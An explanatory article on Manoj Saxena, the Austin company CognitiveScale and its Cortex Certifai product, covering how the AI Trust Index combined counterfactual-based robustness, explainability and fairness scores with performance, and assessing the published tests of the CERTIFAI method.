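# Manoj Saxena, CognitiveScale and the Cortex Certifai trust score

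## Manoj Saxena, CognitiveScale and the commercial case for trusted AI

CognitiveScale was a software company in Austin, Texas, that sold artificial intelligence to businesses, mainly in finance, healthcare and retail, until the sale of its assets in December 2022. In September 2019 it announced Cortex Certifai, a product for testing predictive models, which take in the facts of a case, such as a loan application, and return a prediction or a decision. Certifai tested a model from the outside and summed up the results in one number, the AI Trust Index. The company's chairman, Manoj Saxena, had earlier run the commercial side of IBM's Watson, the question-answering system that beat human contestants on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The sales argument for Certifai was that companies hold back from using AI they don't trust, so measuring trust should make them more willing to use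 it.

### From Watson to CognitiveScale

Saxena had already started and sold two software companies, one to Commerce One in 2001 and one to IBM in 2006, according to the biography in Cognitive World's *Manoj Saxena*. In 2011 he became Watson's first general manager, responsible for turning a quiz-playing system into a product that hospitals and banks would buy. He left in February 2014 to become a managing director of The Entrepreneurs' Fund, as Lev-Ram reported in *IBM Watson chief departs to join Silicon Valley venture fund* (2014). Lev-Ram described the fund as a Silicon Valley firm that already invested in young business-software companies, but some later accounts say Saxena started it. Both are probably right, because he seems to have started a new fund within the existing firm. Gigaom's *Manoj Saxena* lists him as founding managing director of The Entrepreneurs' Fund IV, a $100 million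 fund for "cognitive computing", the term then used for software that learns from data and handles ordinary language.

Saxena left IBM but stayed on as an adviser to the head of its Watson business, and he planned to invest alongside that business. In a farewell post that Burger quoted in *Saxena Leaves IBM, Watson Not Talking* (2014), Saxena described his new job, investing in start-ups that built on Watson, as an extension of his old one.

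CognitiveScale was one of the fund's companies, and people disagree about who founded it. When it came out of secrecy in October 2014, insideHPC's *Big Data Start-up Cognitive Scale Emerges from Stealth* named Matt Sanchez, the former leader of IBM's Watson Labs, as founder and chief technology officer. Saxena was chairman, and his fund was the backer. Taft (2014), in *Ex-IBMers Launch Watson-Based Cognitive Scale*, gave the same roles, but both articles follow the company's announcement so closely that they are hardly independent sources. The introduction to a Built In Austin interview with Sanchez also credits him with founding the company, in 2013.

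Later accounts differ on who founded the company. A trade notice, FinSMEs' *CognitiveScale Closes $21.8M Series B Financing* (2016), said Saxena did, but CognitiveScale (2016), announcing the same funding round, called Sanchez founder and Saxena executive chairman. A sponsored profile, O'Halloran's *As AI evolves, CognitiveScale is doubling down on practicality* (2018), named Sanchez and the chief executive, Akshay Sabhikhi, as co-founders. More recently, AI Speakers Agency's *Manoj Saxena* says Saxena founded the company after Watson, while Champions Speakers' *Manoj Saxena* says he became its executive chairman in 2014.

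The dates make Sanchez the more likely founder. The company said in October 2014 that it had spent 18 months on development, which puts the start in spring 2013, when Saxena was still running Watson. He may have helped to set up the company, but the early reports don't say so, and the Cognitive World biography calls him the founder of a nonprofit, AI Global, and only the chairman of CognitiveScale. Saxena chaired the company and headed the fund that first financed it, so he was a founder only in the loose sense that includes early backers.

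CognitiveScale's first product, a platform called Insights Fabric, searched emails, reviews, social media posts and other loosely organised material for patterns. It did not test models. It had versions for travel, healthcare, retail and financial services. By 2016 the company had two main products. ENGAGE made personalised suggestions to a client's customers, and AMPLIFY advised the client's staff and automated some of their work. In *ML/AI Companies CognitiveScale, People.ai, Artisto on the Move*, the host of the machine-learning podcast TWIML found the company's website full of buzzwords and guessed that it sold a business-intelligence platform, a large store of company data with some machine learning attached.

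O'Halloran, in *CognitiveScale adds another $15M, raising $50M in four years* (2017), reported that the insurer and bank USAA had joined CognitiveScale's investors and planned to use the software for its 12 million customers. CognitiveScale had sold systems that made recommendations, and with Certifai it began to sell inspections of such systems, including ones its customers had built themselves.

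### Saxena on trust, bias and regulation

Saxena has given two accounts of when he began to worry about trust in AI. In an Engadget article, Tarantola's *RAI's certification process aims to prevent AIs from turning into HALs* (2021), he traced the concern to his years at Watson, when prospective customers' most important question was "How do I trust this system?" But in a 2019 lecture at George Washington University, which Wilson reported in *Seeking Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he said that until two years earlier he had thought of technology as good. He gave a similar account in an article for Barclays, *Realising the potential of AI* (2019), writing that while building Watson he had thought about the great things it could do, and was only now thinking about "the dangers of rogue AI". Perhaps customers asked the question in 2011 but he did not take it up until 2017. The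 2019 accounts should carry more weight, because by 2021 he was promoting a certification scheme and the Watson story suited it.

Wilson reports that by then Saxena was warning of society's "own version of Hiroshima" and comparing automated decisions to deals with the devil, in which people hand over more and more data and authority. He also complained that the field focused too much on making money.

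Saxena argued about bias mostly through examples. In Xconomy's *More Than a Tool, A.I. Must Be Used With Society in Mind* (2018), he described Amazon's experimental recruiting software, which had learned from ten years of mostly male résumés to mark women down. In *How to Get Started with AI You can Trust?*, an article for the data-management site Dataversity, he described a soap dispenser that did not respond to dark-skinned hands because its makers had trained it on images of light-skinned ones. He wrote in the same article that AI's biggest problems lie in design and behaviour and are not technical. He also called trust "a very complex concept" and split it into five parts: rights to the data, explainability, fairness, robustness against attack, and compliance with rules.

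Saxena favoured regulation, at least in outline. He told Xconomy that companies and regulators were both responsible for making AI responsible, and in the Barclays article he compared AI to nuclear power, which ends in chaos if nobody regulates it. His advice to companies was much more specific. He said they should hire ethics officers, write a code, use software tools to inspect their systems, set up a review board, and compensate or otherwise help people whom the systems harm. The Barclays article has a plug for CognitiveScale's products right after the comparison with nuclear power. Still, software is only one of the five items on his list, so a company that only bought a score would have fallen well short of his advice.

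He also taught a course on AI ethics at the University of Texas. UT Austin's *Center for Integrated Design Course Featured in The Wall Street Journal* (2019) quotes him making the commercial argument in a *Wall Street Journal* interview: "A lot of brands are going to be damaged by AI."

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans and turns down an applicant who earns $40,000 a year and owes $15,000. The loan officer can see those figures and the model's output, but not how the model produced it. A model is called a black box when people can see only its inputs and outputs, whether because its workings are too complicated to follow or because its owner keeps them secret.

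The officer can still learn something by experiment. She keeps the debt at $15,000 and runs the model again with higher incomes. The model refuses the loan at $42,000 and $44,000 but approves it at $46,000. The decision boundary, the dividing line between inputs that get one outcome and inputs that get the other, lies somewhere between the last two incomes. The altered applicant with $46,000 is a counterfactual explanation of the refusal, meaning a slightly changed version of the input that gets a different outcome. The officer can use it to tell the real applicant that another $6,000 of income would have been enough.

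A refusal usually has many counterfactuals. Cutting the debt to $9,000 might also have worked, and so might being ten years older. The applicant can't act on the age counterfactual, but it might point to age discrimination. A counterfactual shows which change would have altered the result, but not why the model's cutoff is there. The cutoff could reflect real differences in repayment or a quirk of old data.

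Banks have regulatory reasons to understand their models' decisions. The Federal Reserve (2010) told a congressional subcommittee that it examines lenders' credit-scoring systems for both fair lending and "safety and soundness", meaning whether they discriminate and whether they endanger the bank itself. A manager who can't explain why a model refuses applicants is poorly prepared for either examination. Sabhikhi said in Voices in AI's *Episode 57* that finance and healthcare firms must be able to trace why a system gave a particular piece of advice. Insurers have much the same concern when a model sets a premium or flags a claim.

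Saxena explained Certifai roughly as follows in AIwire's *Attacking the AI Trust Gap*. Customers did not have to reveal how their models worked, which mattered because many of them regarded the models as valuable property. They supplied a set of inputs with the resulting outputs, and the software then ran altered versions of those inputs hundreds of thousands or even millions of times. Certifai therefore had to be able to run the model, and a file of past decisions would not have been enough. He said the result was a "fingerprint" of the places where a model turns from biased to unbiased, or from explainable to unexplainable. This description confuses bias with the decision boundary, which separates approvals from refusals. The tester checks for bias by comparing how far different groups of people are from that boundary.

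### The launch

CognitiveScale was making the sales argument for trusted AI before Cortex Certifai existed. In a 2018 press release for a London technology festival, the company said most AI projects were small because companies couldn't build systems that reflected their values, and it offered "Responsible AI" as the answer. In the copy on the website Webinserzionista, Saxena said AI would spread once people and businesses felt secure with it.

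CognitiveScale (2019) made a sharper version of this case when it announced Certifai on September 16, 2019. It argued that most automated decision systems work as black boxes, so businesses worry about the risk and adopt AI more slowly than they otherwise would. Certifai would find the weaknesses in almost any such model and score them. It would show how the model had reached a prediction, what a person could do to change an unfavourable result, whether the model had been unfair to a group, and how easily someone could fool it. Sanchez said that security sold as an online service had helped businesses move their computing onto the internet, and that "Trust as a Service" would do the same for AI. Saxena drew a similar parallel with website security two years later in the Engadget article.

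CognitiveScale cited a survey by Dimensional Research as evidence that mistrust was the obstacle. It said that nearly eight out of ten organisations had reported AI projects that had stalled "due to issues of data quality and model confidence". The survey, which had 227 participants, was published by Alegion, another Austin company, which sold tools for preparing training data. Alegion had reported the stalled projects as one finding and, as another, that 96% of those organisations had run into problems with data quality, with labelling data, and with building confidence in their models. CognitiveScale's wording made the second finding the cause of the first. Alegion's chief executive did name a main cause, the volume and quality of training data, which was the problem Alegion sold tools to fix. A trust score would have done little to help a company whose project had stalled because it lacked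 good data.

The argument is therefore plausible but mostly unsupported. Managers do turn down recommendations they can't understand, as AIwire also observed. But in September 2019 nobody could know whether a score would change their minds, because CognitiveScale was only beginning to offer Certifai to selected customers by invitation. An accurate score would also sometimes be low, and a low score is a reason to stop a project. Saxena has kept making the argument. In an interview with SiliconANGLE (2025) about his next company, Trustwise, he put the failure rate of AI projects at 82% and gave the reason as "people are scared".

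### The comparison with a credit score

CognitiveScale called the AI Trust Index the first "FICO-like" risk score for black-box models, a comparison most American business readers would have understood at once. A FICO score is a brand of credit score, a number lenders use to judge how likely a person is to repay a loan. Lenders consult it when deciding whether to lend, at what interest rate and up to what limit, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *What is a FICO score?*. CognitiveScale implied that a busy person could likewise act on its index, a single number on a familiar kind of scale, without reading the details behind it.

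But lenders rely on credit scores because anyone with the records can check them. Developers build a credit score to predict a definite event, such as a borrower falling seriously behind on at least one account within a set period. An analyst can score a large number of people, wait for the period to end, and count how many fell behind. The Federal Reserve did this kind of check in its 2007 study of credit scoring, using scores other than FICO's, and found that people with higher scores defaulted less often, both in the population as a whole and in every major demographic group. The same method exposed a failure during the housing crisis of 2007 to 2009, when mortgage delinquencies rose markedly among people with high credit scores and researchers could see that the scores had misjudged them.

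At the launch, CognitiveScale named no outcome that could be used to check its trust score, as default is used to check a credit score. Some of the parts could have been tested separately. For explanations, one could follow refused applicants who made the suggested change and applied again, and see how many got the loan. For robustness, one could count how often bad data or deliberate trickery caused the model to make errors in use, and for fairness, the complaints that a regulator or court upheld. But these are different events, and a model could do well on one and badly on another. A credit scorer can weight each ingredient by how well it helps to predict default. Without a common outcome, the weights in a trust score depend on somebody's judgement.

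Cases were also scarce. More than half of the enterprises in Alegion's survey had undertaken fewer than four AI projects, whereas credit bureaus hold records on millions of borrowers.

Based on its sales argument, CognitiveScale could have measured whether models with high scores went into use sooner than models with low ones. A positive result would have been good for the business and shown that managers believed the score, but it would not have shown whether they were right to believe it.

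Saxena later made a better comparison. By 2021 he hoped that the certification scheme of his nonprofit, by then called the Responsible AI Institute, would become for AI what LEED is for buildings. LEED is a green-building certification that awards points for features of a design, and the total records how well the building meets an agreed list of requirements. The AI Trust Index was closer to this kind of total than to a forecast of default.

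## How Cortex Certifai calculated its trust score

A scan required the customer to provide a connection to the model and an evaluation dataset, according to Henderson, Sharma and colleagues in *Certifai*, the company's 2020 conference paper on the product. The software used the connection to send cases to the model and read back its decisions. The dataset was a table of cases like those the model would receive in use, with a row for each case and a column for each feature, such as income or age. The software took rows from the table and searched for the nearest counterfactual to each. Three of the four components of the AI Trust Index (ATX) normally came from those counterfactuals, and the fourth was an ordinary measure of performance such as accuracy.

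According to CognitiveScale's *Changelog*, in March 2022 the company added a way to scan a table of past decisions without running the model, but such a scan could not produce a robustness or explainability score.

### The search for a counterfactual

Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, in *CERTIFAI* (2020), the paper on the research algorithm behind the product, put the problem in one line. Let x be the original case, f(x) the model's decision on it, and c an altered case. The task is then to

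minimise d(x, c) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x),

where d is the distance between the two cases. In the loan example, that means finding the applicant most like the refused one whom the model would approve.

The software had no access to the decision boundary, so it searched by trial and error with a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on natural selection. The algorithm first generates random applicants and keeps only those who get the other outcome. It gives each one a fitness of 1/d(x, c), so that closer candidates are fitter, and selects the fittest. It then changes some feature values at random (mutation) and swaps some values between candidates (crossover). A few of the new candidates will be back on the refused side of the boundary, so the algorithm discards them and begins another round with the rest. An early candidate might earn $90,000 and owe nothing. After many rounds, the best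 one might earn $46,000 and have the same debt as the real applicant.

By default, Certifai worked with 4,000 candidates for each counterfactual, according to CognitiveScale's *Configuration Files*. It processed at least 100 rows, then stopped early once its average distance was within 10% of the true average at a 95% confidence level. For 100 rows, the first round alone takes about 400,000 candidates, which fits Saxena's remark that Certifai ran altered inputs hundreds of thousands or millions of times. He told AIwire that a scan could take six to eight hours, or tens of hours on slower hardware.

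The software checks that the model gives the counterfactual a different outcome, but its search may miss a closer counterfactual. Any such miss makes the measured distance too long, so a poor search makes a model look more robust than it is. CognitiveScale's *Certifai Algorithm Primer* defends the method by comparing it with Google's What-If Tool, which picks the nearest real case in the dataset. Certifai could invent cases, so it could usually find a closer one.

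Dollars and years can't be added directly, so measuring distance requires a common scale. According to the product's glossary, CognitiveScale divided each numerical change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from the middle one. A change of category, such as from renting to owning a home, counted as 1. Suppose the median absolute deviation is $12,000 for income and $6,000 for debt. The refused applicant could get the loan with another $6,000 of income, a distance of 0.5, or with $6,000 less debt, a distance of 1. The search would return the higher income because its distance is smaller, without considering which change is easier to make. The distance also depends on how the changes are combined. *CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019), an earlier version of the research paper, weights numerical and categorical changes by the share of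 features of each kind, while the 2020 version simply adds them.

Customers could limit which features the search changed. CognitiveScale's *Scan Definition Reference* describes how to lock a feature, keep it within a range, or cap the percentage by which it could move. Without such limits, the software might recommend changes an applicant couldn't make, such as becoming ten years younger. When it calculated fairness, it automatically locked the feature that defined the groups, so a woman's counterfactual could not be a man. The company lists explainability and burden-based fairness, but not robustness, among the calculations these limits affect. The distinction is sensible because a fraudster can lie about their age even though they can't change it.

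The condition f(c) ≠ f(x) requires only that two decisions differ, so the search itself does not test for bias. The "fingerprint" Saxena described could therefore show only where decisions change. The software calculated bias afterwards from the average distances of whole groups.

### Robustness and explainability

Robustness is the average distance from the cases to their counterfactuals. Sharma and colleagues call this average the CERScore. CognitiveScale's *Robustness* explains that it covers changes from refused to approved and from approved to refused. If the average is large, small errors or lies in the data will rarely flip a decision.

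To compare models trained on different data, the researchers divided this average by the typical distance between two cases of the same class. CognitiveScale converted the result into a score from 0 to 100 with a proprietary function, disclosing only that the function is non-linear and that longer distances give higher scores. An outsider can therefore rank models by robustness but can't recompute their scores or say what a ten-point gap means. This is a problem when the score goes into an average, because the size of the gap then affects the result.

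A very high robustness score isn't necessarily good, because a model whose decisions barely depend on its inputs can also score high. CognitiveScale's *Interpret Scan Results for Data Scientists* recommended choosing a model by its accuracy or a similar measure, noting its robustness score, and then checking that the score did not drift too far below or above that value in use.

The explainability score depended on how many features differed between a case and its counterfactual. CognitiveScale's *Explainability and Explanations* describes explainability as the average simplicity of the explanations. By default, a counterfactual scored 100 if it changed one feature, 80 for two, 50 for three, 20 for four and 0 for five or more. If half of a model's counterfactuals changed one feature and half changed three, the model scored 75. The search for counterfactuals also favoured those with few changes,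 so the score partly reflected how the company built the search.

A short explanation can score well and still be bad. CognitiveScale's *Interpret Scan Results* describes a diabetes model that predicted no diabetes for a patient with a glucose level of 155, but diabetes for an otherwise identical patient with a level of 154. The company called this behaviour questionable, since more glucose usually makes diabetes more likely. The explanation still earns the full 100 points because only one feature changes. The company found the problem by reading the explanation, and the explainability score would not have revealed it.

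### Fairness and burden

To measure fairness, the software by default calculated each group's burden, the average change its members would need to get the favourable outcome. Members who already have that outcome count as zero in the average. If a bank refuses 40 of 100 women, and the refused women are on average 0.5 from approval, the burden on women is 40 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.2. If the model didn't use gender as an input, the customer could supply it separately, so the scan could detect indirect bias, such as when a model treats men and women differently because it uses height.

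CognitiveScale's *Fairness* gives two reasons for using burden. Burden reflects how hard it is to reach a better outcome, which a simple comparison of approval rates does not. It also needs no record of what each applicant deserved or later did, and such records may contain old prejudices.

The software then compared the burdens with a Gini index, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes, and subtracted the index from 1. Equal burdens gave a fairness score of 100. If one group carried the whole burden, the score was 0. The documentation names the Gini index without writing out a formula, and one guide calls the score "gini-like". For two groups with burdens b₁ and b₂, a simple formula fits both of those end points:

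fairness = 100 × (1 − |b₁ − b₂| / (b₁ + b₂)).

The formula can be tested on an example in the company's guide for data scientists, which used simulated data. One group had a burden of around 0.175 and the other around 0.05. Their difference is 0.125 and their sum is 0.225, so the formula gives 1 − 0.125/0.225, or about 44 out of 100. CognitiveScale reported 41.8, with a range of 27 to 56. Rounding is enough to explain the gap, since the score would be about 42 if the smaller burden were 0.046. The textbook Gini index for two groups is half the ratio used here and would give a score of 72, well outside the reported range, so the company almost certainly used a rescaled version.

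That range is wide, so a few points of fairness may not mean much. In another run, the company assigned people to the two groups at random, so there was no bias to find, and the score was 93. Chance differences between groups can only lower the score from 100.

Burden has a less obvious weakness because it multiplies how often a group is refused by how far its refused members are, on average, from approval. Suppose the bank that refuses 40 of 100 women at an average distance of 0.5 also refuses 10 of 100 men at an average distance of 2. Both groups then have a burden of 0.2, so the fairness score is 100, although the bank refuses women four times as often. The customer could instead choose another fairness measure, such as demographic parity, which compares the rates of each outcome and would give this bank 67 under the company's formula.

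If a customer checked fairness for several features, such as age and marital status, the overall fairness score was the lowest of the individual scores. This is stricter than an average, because a high score for age can't make up for a low score for marital status.

### One distance in two scores

Robustness and burden both depend on distances to counterfactuals, and a longer distance can be good for the lender but bad for the applicant. Suppose a bank replaces its model with one that refuses the same people but puts each of them twice as far from approval. In the example from the company's guide, the burdens rise from 0.175 and 0.05 to 0.35 and 0.10. The fairness score doesn't change, because 0.25/0.45 equals 0.125/0.225.

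Robustness goes up when the refused applicants' distances from the boundary double. If 40 of 100 applicants are refused and everyone starts at a distance of 0.5, the average distance rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Explainability stays the same if the same features have to change, only by more. With accuracy also unchanged, the ATX rises, although every refused applicant must now move twice as far to be approved.

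This assumes that approved applicants stay where they were and that burden is proportional to distance. In practice, a boundary that moves away from refused applicants may move closer to approved ones, which would cancel some of the gain. The company's guide for data scientists defines burden as an average distance, but its page on fairness says only that burden rises with distance. If the relationship is curved, the fairness score could shift a little. Either way, the score compares groups, so a model gets full marks if the burden is equally high for all of them.

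### The weighted average

The remaining component, performance, was a single number chosen by the customer. Certifai could calculate accuracy and several alternatives, but the customer could also enter a value between 0 and 1 from its own measure. By default, performance made up a quarter of the ATX.

The index is a weighted average of the four scores. CognitiveScale's *AI Trust Index* says that all four have the same weight by default, and that a customer can give a component a weight of zero if it isn't relevant. Two invented models show what the averaging does:

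| | Performance | Robustness | Explainability | Fairness | ATX, equal weights | ATX, fairness at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 67.5 | 76.7 |
| Model B | 80 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 67.5 | 70.0 |

With equal weights the models tie at 67.5, so a manager who saw only the ATX would have no reason to prefer either. Model A is more accurate and easier to explain, but under the two-group formula its fairness score of 40 means that one group has four times the burden of the other. For model B the ratio is a little over two to one. If the customer gives no weight to fairness, which is model A's worst quality, model A scores almost seven points higher than model B.

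A zero weight can be justified. CognitiveScale left fairness out of its diabetes example because the patients all came from one demographic group. But the calculation is the same whether a customer drops a component because it is irrelevant or because it is embarrassing.

The company acknowledged that the choice of weights can change which model scores highest. In its example of four loan models, one had the best performance and the worst fairness, a second had the highest ATX with equal weights, and a third had the highest ATX when performance counted for more and explainability for less.

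CognitiveScale's design for the index is defensible. A hospital and a lender have different priorities, so adjustable weights are better than a fixed formula that suits neither. The dashboard showed each component next to the total, and users could click through to individual explanations. The company declined to set pass marks for robustness or fairness, comparing them with accuracy because 80% accuracy may be good for one purpose and unacceptable for another.

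This works well for a data scientist comparing several models on the same data, the use Henderson and colleagues had in mind, but much less well for a "FICO-like" score. Lenders can compare two people's credit scores because the same formula produced both. Two companies with an ATX of 70 might have used different weights, fairness measures and performance measures, and certainly different data. In *Certify Trustworthiness of Your AI Applications With Cortex Certifai*, a note for the research firm Info-Tech, Modjeska wrote that customers could use the score to compare a model with others in their industry, but that would have required the whole industry to agree on the settings first.

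### Whether Certifai ever calculated compliance

CognitiveScale advertised a broader index than this one. Its launch announcement (CognitiveScale, 2019) listed five dimensions: fairness, explainability, robustness, data rights and compliance. Modjeska, drawing on a product description from the same day, listed six, adding accuracy and auditability but leaving out data rights. An award announcement that November (CognitiveScale, 2019) also listed six, this time including effectiveness and data quality. In April 2020, CognitiveScale (2020) said that the index combined "accuracy, fairness, explainability, robustness, and compliance metrics". Red Hat Marketplace's sales listing, *Cortex Certifai*, advertised scores for compliance and data drift, meaning changes over time in the data that a model receives.

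The technical documentation does not include most of these. Customers could set weights for only four components: explainability, robustness, fairness and performance. A scan could not evaluate compliance either.

The product had a compliance feature that used the scores, but compliance did not feed into the index. CognitiveScale's *AI Risk Assessment Questionnaire and Policy Select* describes the tool, which was available to customers from July 2020. The customer answered questions about the project, picked the components to check, and entered the lowest acceptable score for each. According to CognitiveScale's *Risk and Policy Tool Basic Use*, the software compared the scan with those minimums and reported a pass or a fail. A pass meant that the model had met the customer's own policy. A bank with a minimum fairness score of 30 would have passed the model that scored 41.8, whatever the law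 on discrimination required.

CognitiveScale added checks for data quality and drift to Certifai in March 2022. Its *Data Statistics and Drift Monitoring* states that the output of these checks is "NOT calculated as part of the ATX score".

Data rights and auditability would have been hard to calculate. For example, querying a loan model can't show whether the bank had permission to use the records that trained it. Kottaram, the company's chief architect, defined compliance as operating within regulations and being built and controlled in an auditable way. He included the legal justification for using data in data quality.

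Compliance was not a component of the ATX in any version the company documented. The changelog, which goes back to February 2020, has no entry for adding or removing one. The trial version of autumn 2019 is harder to check, but the 2019 research paper has no formula for compliance, so that version probably didn't include it either. On its page about the index, the company defines the ATX as an average of four scores but also claims that it "captures" risks from non-compliance, data quality and data privacy. At best, this means that a poor fairness score may hint at a breach of discrimination law.

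The advertising eventually matched the calculation. CognitiveScale (2021) listed the dimensions of the index as robustness, fairness, explainability and performance when it announced a partnership with the technology firm Ascendum in June 2021.

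## What the published tests of the method showed

Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh tested the CERTIFAI algorithm in a 2019 paper and its 2020 conference version. Both versions report the same robustness scores and main examples of explanations, but the main text of the conference version leaves out a fairness test on individuals and two surprisingly high accuracy figures. The experiments tested the algorithm, not Cortex Certifai, and none produced an AI Trust Index.

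### Robustness

The largest experiment tested three neural networks that recognise objects in photographs. Sharma and colleagues took 50 images from each of 100 categories of ImageNet, a standard photo collection. For each of the 5,000 images, they searched for the most similar image that the network would put in its second-choice category. They defined distance as 1 divided by a similarity index, so an identical image would score 1 and a less similar one higher. The average distance, or CERScore, was 1.17 for Inception-v3, 1.08 for MobileNet and 1.06 for ResNet-50.

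They compared these results with CLEVER, an existing robustness measure that needs access to a network's internals. CLEVER ranked the networks in the same order, with scores of 0.229, 0.151 and 0.137. This is encouraging for a method that uses only outputs, but two unrelated measures would agree on the order of three networks one time in six by chance. The 95% confidence intervals for ResNet-50 (1.05 to 1.08) and MobileNet (1.06 to 1.09) also overlap. At most, the experiment separates Inception-v3 from the other two, and Inception-v3's interval starts at 1.09, where MobileNet's ends.

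Cortex Certifai took only tables of data, so the image results say little about the product. The researchers also compared three types of model on three small tables, using the version of the CERScore meant for comparisons across datasets. The results were as follows, with accuracy on test data in brackets:

| Model | Diabetes, 768 cases | Breast cancer, 569 cases | Iris flowers, 150 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
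| Decision tree | 0.074 (73.25%) | 0.081 (95.80%) | 0.132 (95.67%) |
| Support vector machine | 0.387 (81.42%) | 0.121 (96.50%) | 0.235 (95.67%) |
| Neural network | 0.486 (98.61%) | 0.124 (96.50%) | 0.241 (95.67%) |

The neural network scored highest on every dataset and the decision tree lowest. On the iris data all three models were equally accurate, so the score measures something other than accuracy. But the gaps between the two stronger models on the last two datasets are tiny, and the researchers gave no confidence intervals for them. They also used no second measure of robustness here, although they had used CLEVER for images. They could have added small errors to the inputs and counted how many decisions changed.

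### Explanations

The researchers then trained a neural network to predict diabetes risk. It classified one person with a body mass index of 35.3 and a glucose level of 115 as at risk. With no limits on the search, the counterfactual lowered the person's body mass index to 10.1, which the researchers rightly called infeasible. When they limited the feature values, the search lowered the person's glucose to 71 instead. (Both versions of the paper give the reduction as 34, but it is 44.) For a second person, the unlimited search produced a counterfactual that was ten years older.

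The researchers used these examples to argue that users should set limits, and the examples support that argument. The nearest counterfactual can be useless as advice, and neither the algorithm nor CognitiveScale's later explainability score can detect when it is.

As a further check, the researchers counted how often each feature changed across all the diabetes counterfactuals. Body mass index and glucose ranked as the most important, much as they did in XGBoost, a widely used program that builds models from decision trees. This is weak support, because XGBoost had built a different model from the same data. The two rankings may agree about diabetes even if the counterfactuals don't describe the neural network well. In the conference version, Sharma and colleagues left a comparison with other kinds of explanation, using real users, to future work.

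### Fairness

To test fairness, the researchers used Adult, a set of 48,842 US census records from which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They picked 100 people at random for whom their network predicted the lower income. They ran the search twice for each person, once with race or gender locked and once with it free to change.

Sharma and colleagues reported three of the 100 results. Allowing race to change raised the first person's fitness score from 0.63 to 0.87, which means the counterfactual was 28% closer. Allowing gender to change raised the second person's score from 0.41 to 0.62, which means the counterfactual was 34% closer. The third person's score stayed at 0.81 when race was allowed to change. The researchers took the first two results as evidence that the model was unfair and the third as evidence that it was fair.

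Letting one more feature change can't move the true nearest counterfactual farther away, since every earlier option is still available. If the search were perfect, any gain from letting race change would show that the model responds to race, because changing race adds distance and would otherwise not help. But the search is partly random, so a gain, especially a small one, could come from a luckier second run. Gains of 28% and 34% look too large to be luck, but it is hard to be sure without the other 97 results or some repeated runs with nothing changed.

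The researchers also calculated the average burden by race for everyone in the training data with the unfavourable outcome. It was higher for Black people and people recorded as "Other" than for the remaining groups. This average leaves out people with the favourable outcome, whom Cortex Certifai counted as zero, so it shows how far people with the unfavourable outcome were from a better prediction, but not how many of them were in each group.

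### Accuracies that look too high

The 2019 version reports that the networks behind these examples were 99.2% accurate on Adult and 99.6% on diabetes. Models usually get roughly 85% on Adult and 75 to 80% on this diabetes dataset. The researchers' own decision tree and support vector machine got 73% and 81% on diabetes. In *RAISE*, Nguyen and Do (2025) trained three more recent networks on a census income task and also got lower scores, with an F1, a related measure of correct classification, of about 0.84.

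The diabetes figure of 99.6% is also hard to reconcile with the size of the test set. The researchers said they held back 20% of the 768 records for testing, which is about 154. One error in 154 gives 99.35% and no errors gives 100%, so a single test on that many records can't give 99.6%. Three errors in all 768 records would, but that test would have included the training records. An average over several tests could also give 99.6%.

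Most likely, information from the test data leaked into training, or the researchers measured accuracy on data the networks had already seen. This doesn't invalidate the algorithm, which can search for counterfactuals in bad models as well as good ones. But the examples of explanations and the burdens by race probably come from networks unlike any that a careful bank or hospital would use. The conference version drops both figures from its main text but keeps the 98.61% for diabetes in its table.

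### The company's demonstration

CognitiveScale's demonstration on simulated data is a better test of the fairness score, because the company knew in advance what the answer should be. It generated points with two features, trained a network to sort them into a favourable and an unfavourable class, and assigned the points to groups A and B in three ways. CognitiveScale reported these scores:

| How the company assigned the groups | Fairness score | Range |
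|---|---|---|
| Group matches the true class exactly | 7.2 | 2 to 14 |
| Group decided at random | 93.0 | 80 to 99 |
| Group A has 75% of the unfavourable class and 25% of the favourable | 41.8 | 27 to 56 |

The scores are in the right order and their ranges don't overlap, so on simple data the score can distinguish between extreme, moderate and no differences between groups.

In the first case, the network made few errors. Nearly everyone in group A got the unfavourable prediction because everyone in group A belonged to the unfavourable class, so an accurate model had to score badly on fairness. A low fairness score therefore shows that burdens are unequal, but finding the cause takes further investigation.

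The company also trained a series of networks with increasingly simple decision boundaries. The robustness score was below 0.15 for the networks that fitted the training data too closely and 21.09 for the one the company preferred. That network also had the best accuracy on test data, so the robustness score only confirmed the choice. The result makes the earlier diabetes table even harder to explain, because the most robust of its three networks had a suspiciously high accuracy of 98.61%. If that network fitted the data too closely, it should not have been the most robust.

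### Tests by outside researchers

At least two outside teams wrote their own versions of CERTIFAI because they couldn't get the original code. Their results therefore apply to the published method and not necessarily to Cortex Certifai, which CognitiveScale had developed further.

Schleich and colleagues ran the more informative test in *GeCo* (2021), which introduced a competing algorithm of the same name. They took 5,000 people with unfavourable predictions from Adult and from a dataset on credit card defaults in Taiwan, and used a single decision tree as the model. Their version of CERTIFAI took 5.6 times as long as GeCo and found counterfactuals that were further away on average. On the credit data, it changed an average of 3.15 features, compared with 1.27 for GeCo and 3.97 for their version of Google's What-If Tool. The better result against the What-If Tool gives some support to CognitiveScale's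 claim that inventing cases works better than picking real ones.

Schleich and colleagues' version also found no counterfactual for 2.1% of the Adult cases, partly because of how they chose the first candidates. They thought the original paper was unclear about this step, so they used real people from the dataset who had the favourable outcome and met the limits on what could change, and sometimes there were none. The original algorithm generates its first candidates at random and need not fail in this way. Schleich and colleagues also had an interest in their own algorithm performing better.

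Even so, the comparison confirms a weakness in the trust score, which depends on the search algorithm as well as the model. The two algorithms were run on the same model and the same people but found counterfactuals at different distances, so the worse search would have produced a higher robustness score. The explainability score would have changed too, because on CognitiveScale's default scale an average of 1.27 changed features is worth about 95 points, while 3.15 is probably worth around 50. The product's search favoured counterfactuals with few changes, so it may have done better than this version.

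Ruiz-Torrubiano got a similar result in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Using Cardinality Constraints* (2024), using a public copy of CERTIFAI that may not be the original authors' code. On a small dataset about choosing drugs for patients, the counterfactuals changed an average of 3.1 of the five features. In one example, only the patient's sex stayed the same. When Ruiz-Torrubiano added a penalty for changing more than two features, the algorithm found a counterfactual for the same patient that changed just two. However, he ran the search for only 10 rounds, while the original experiments used 300 or more. A longer search might have removed some of the unnecessary changes.

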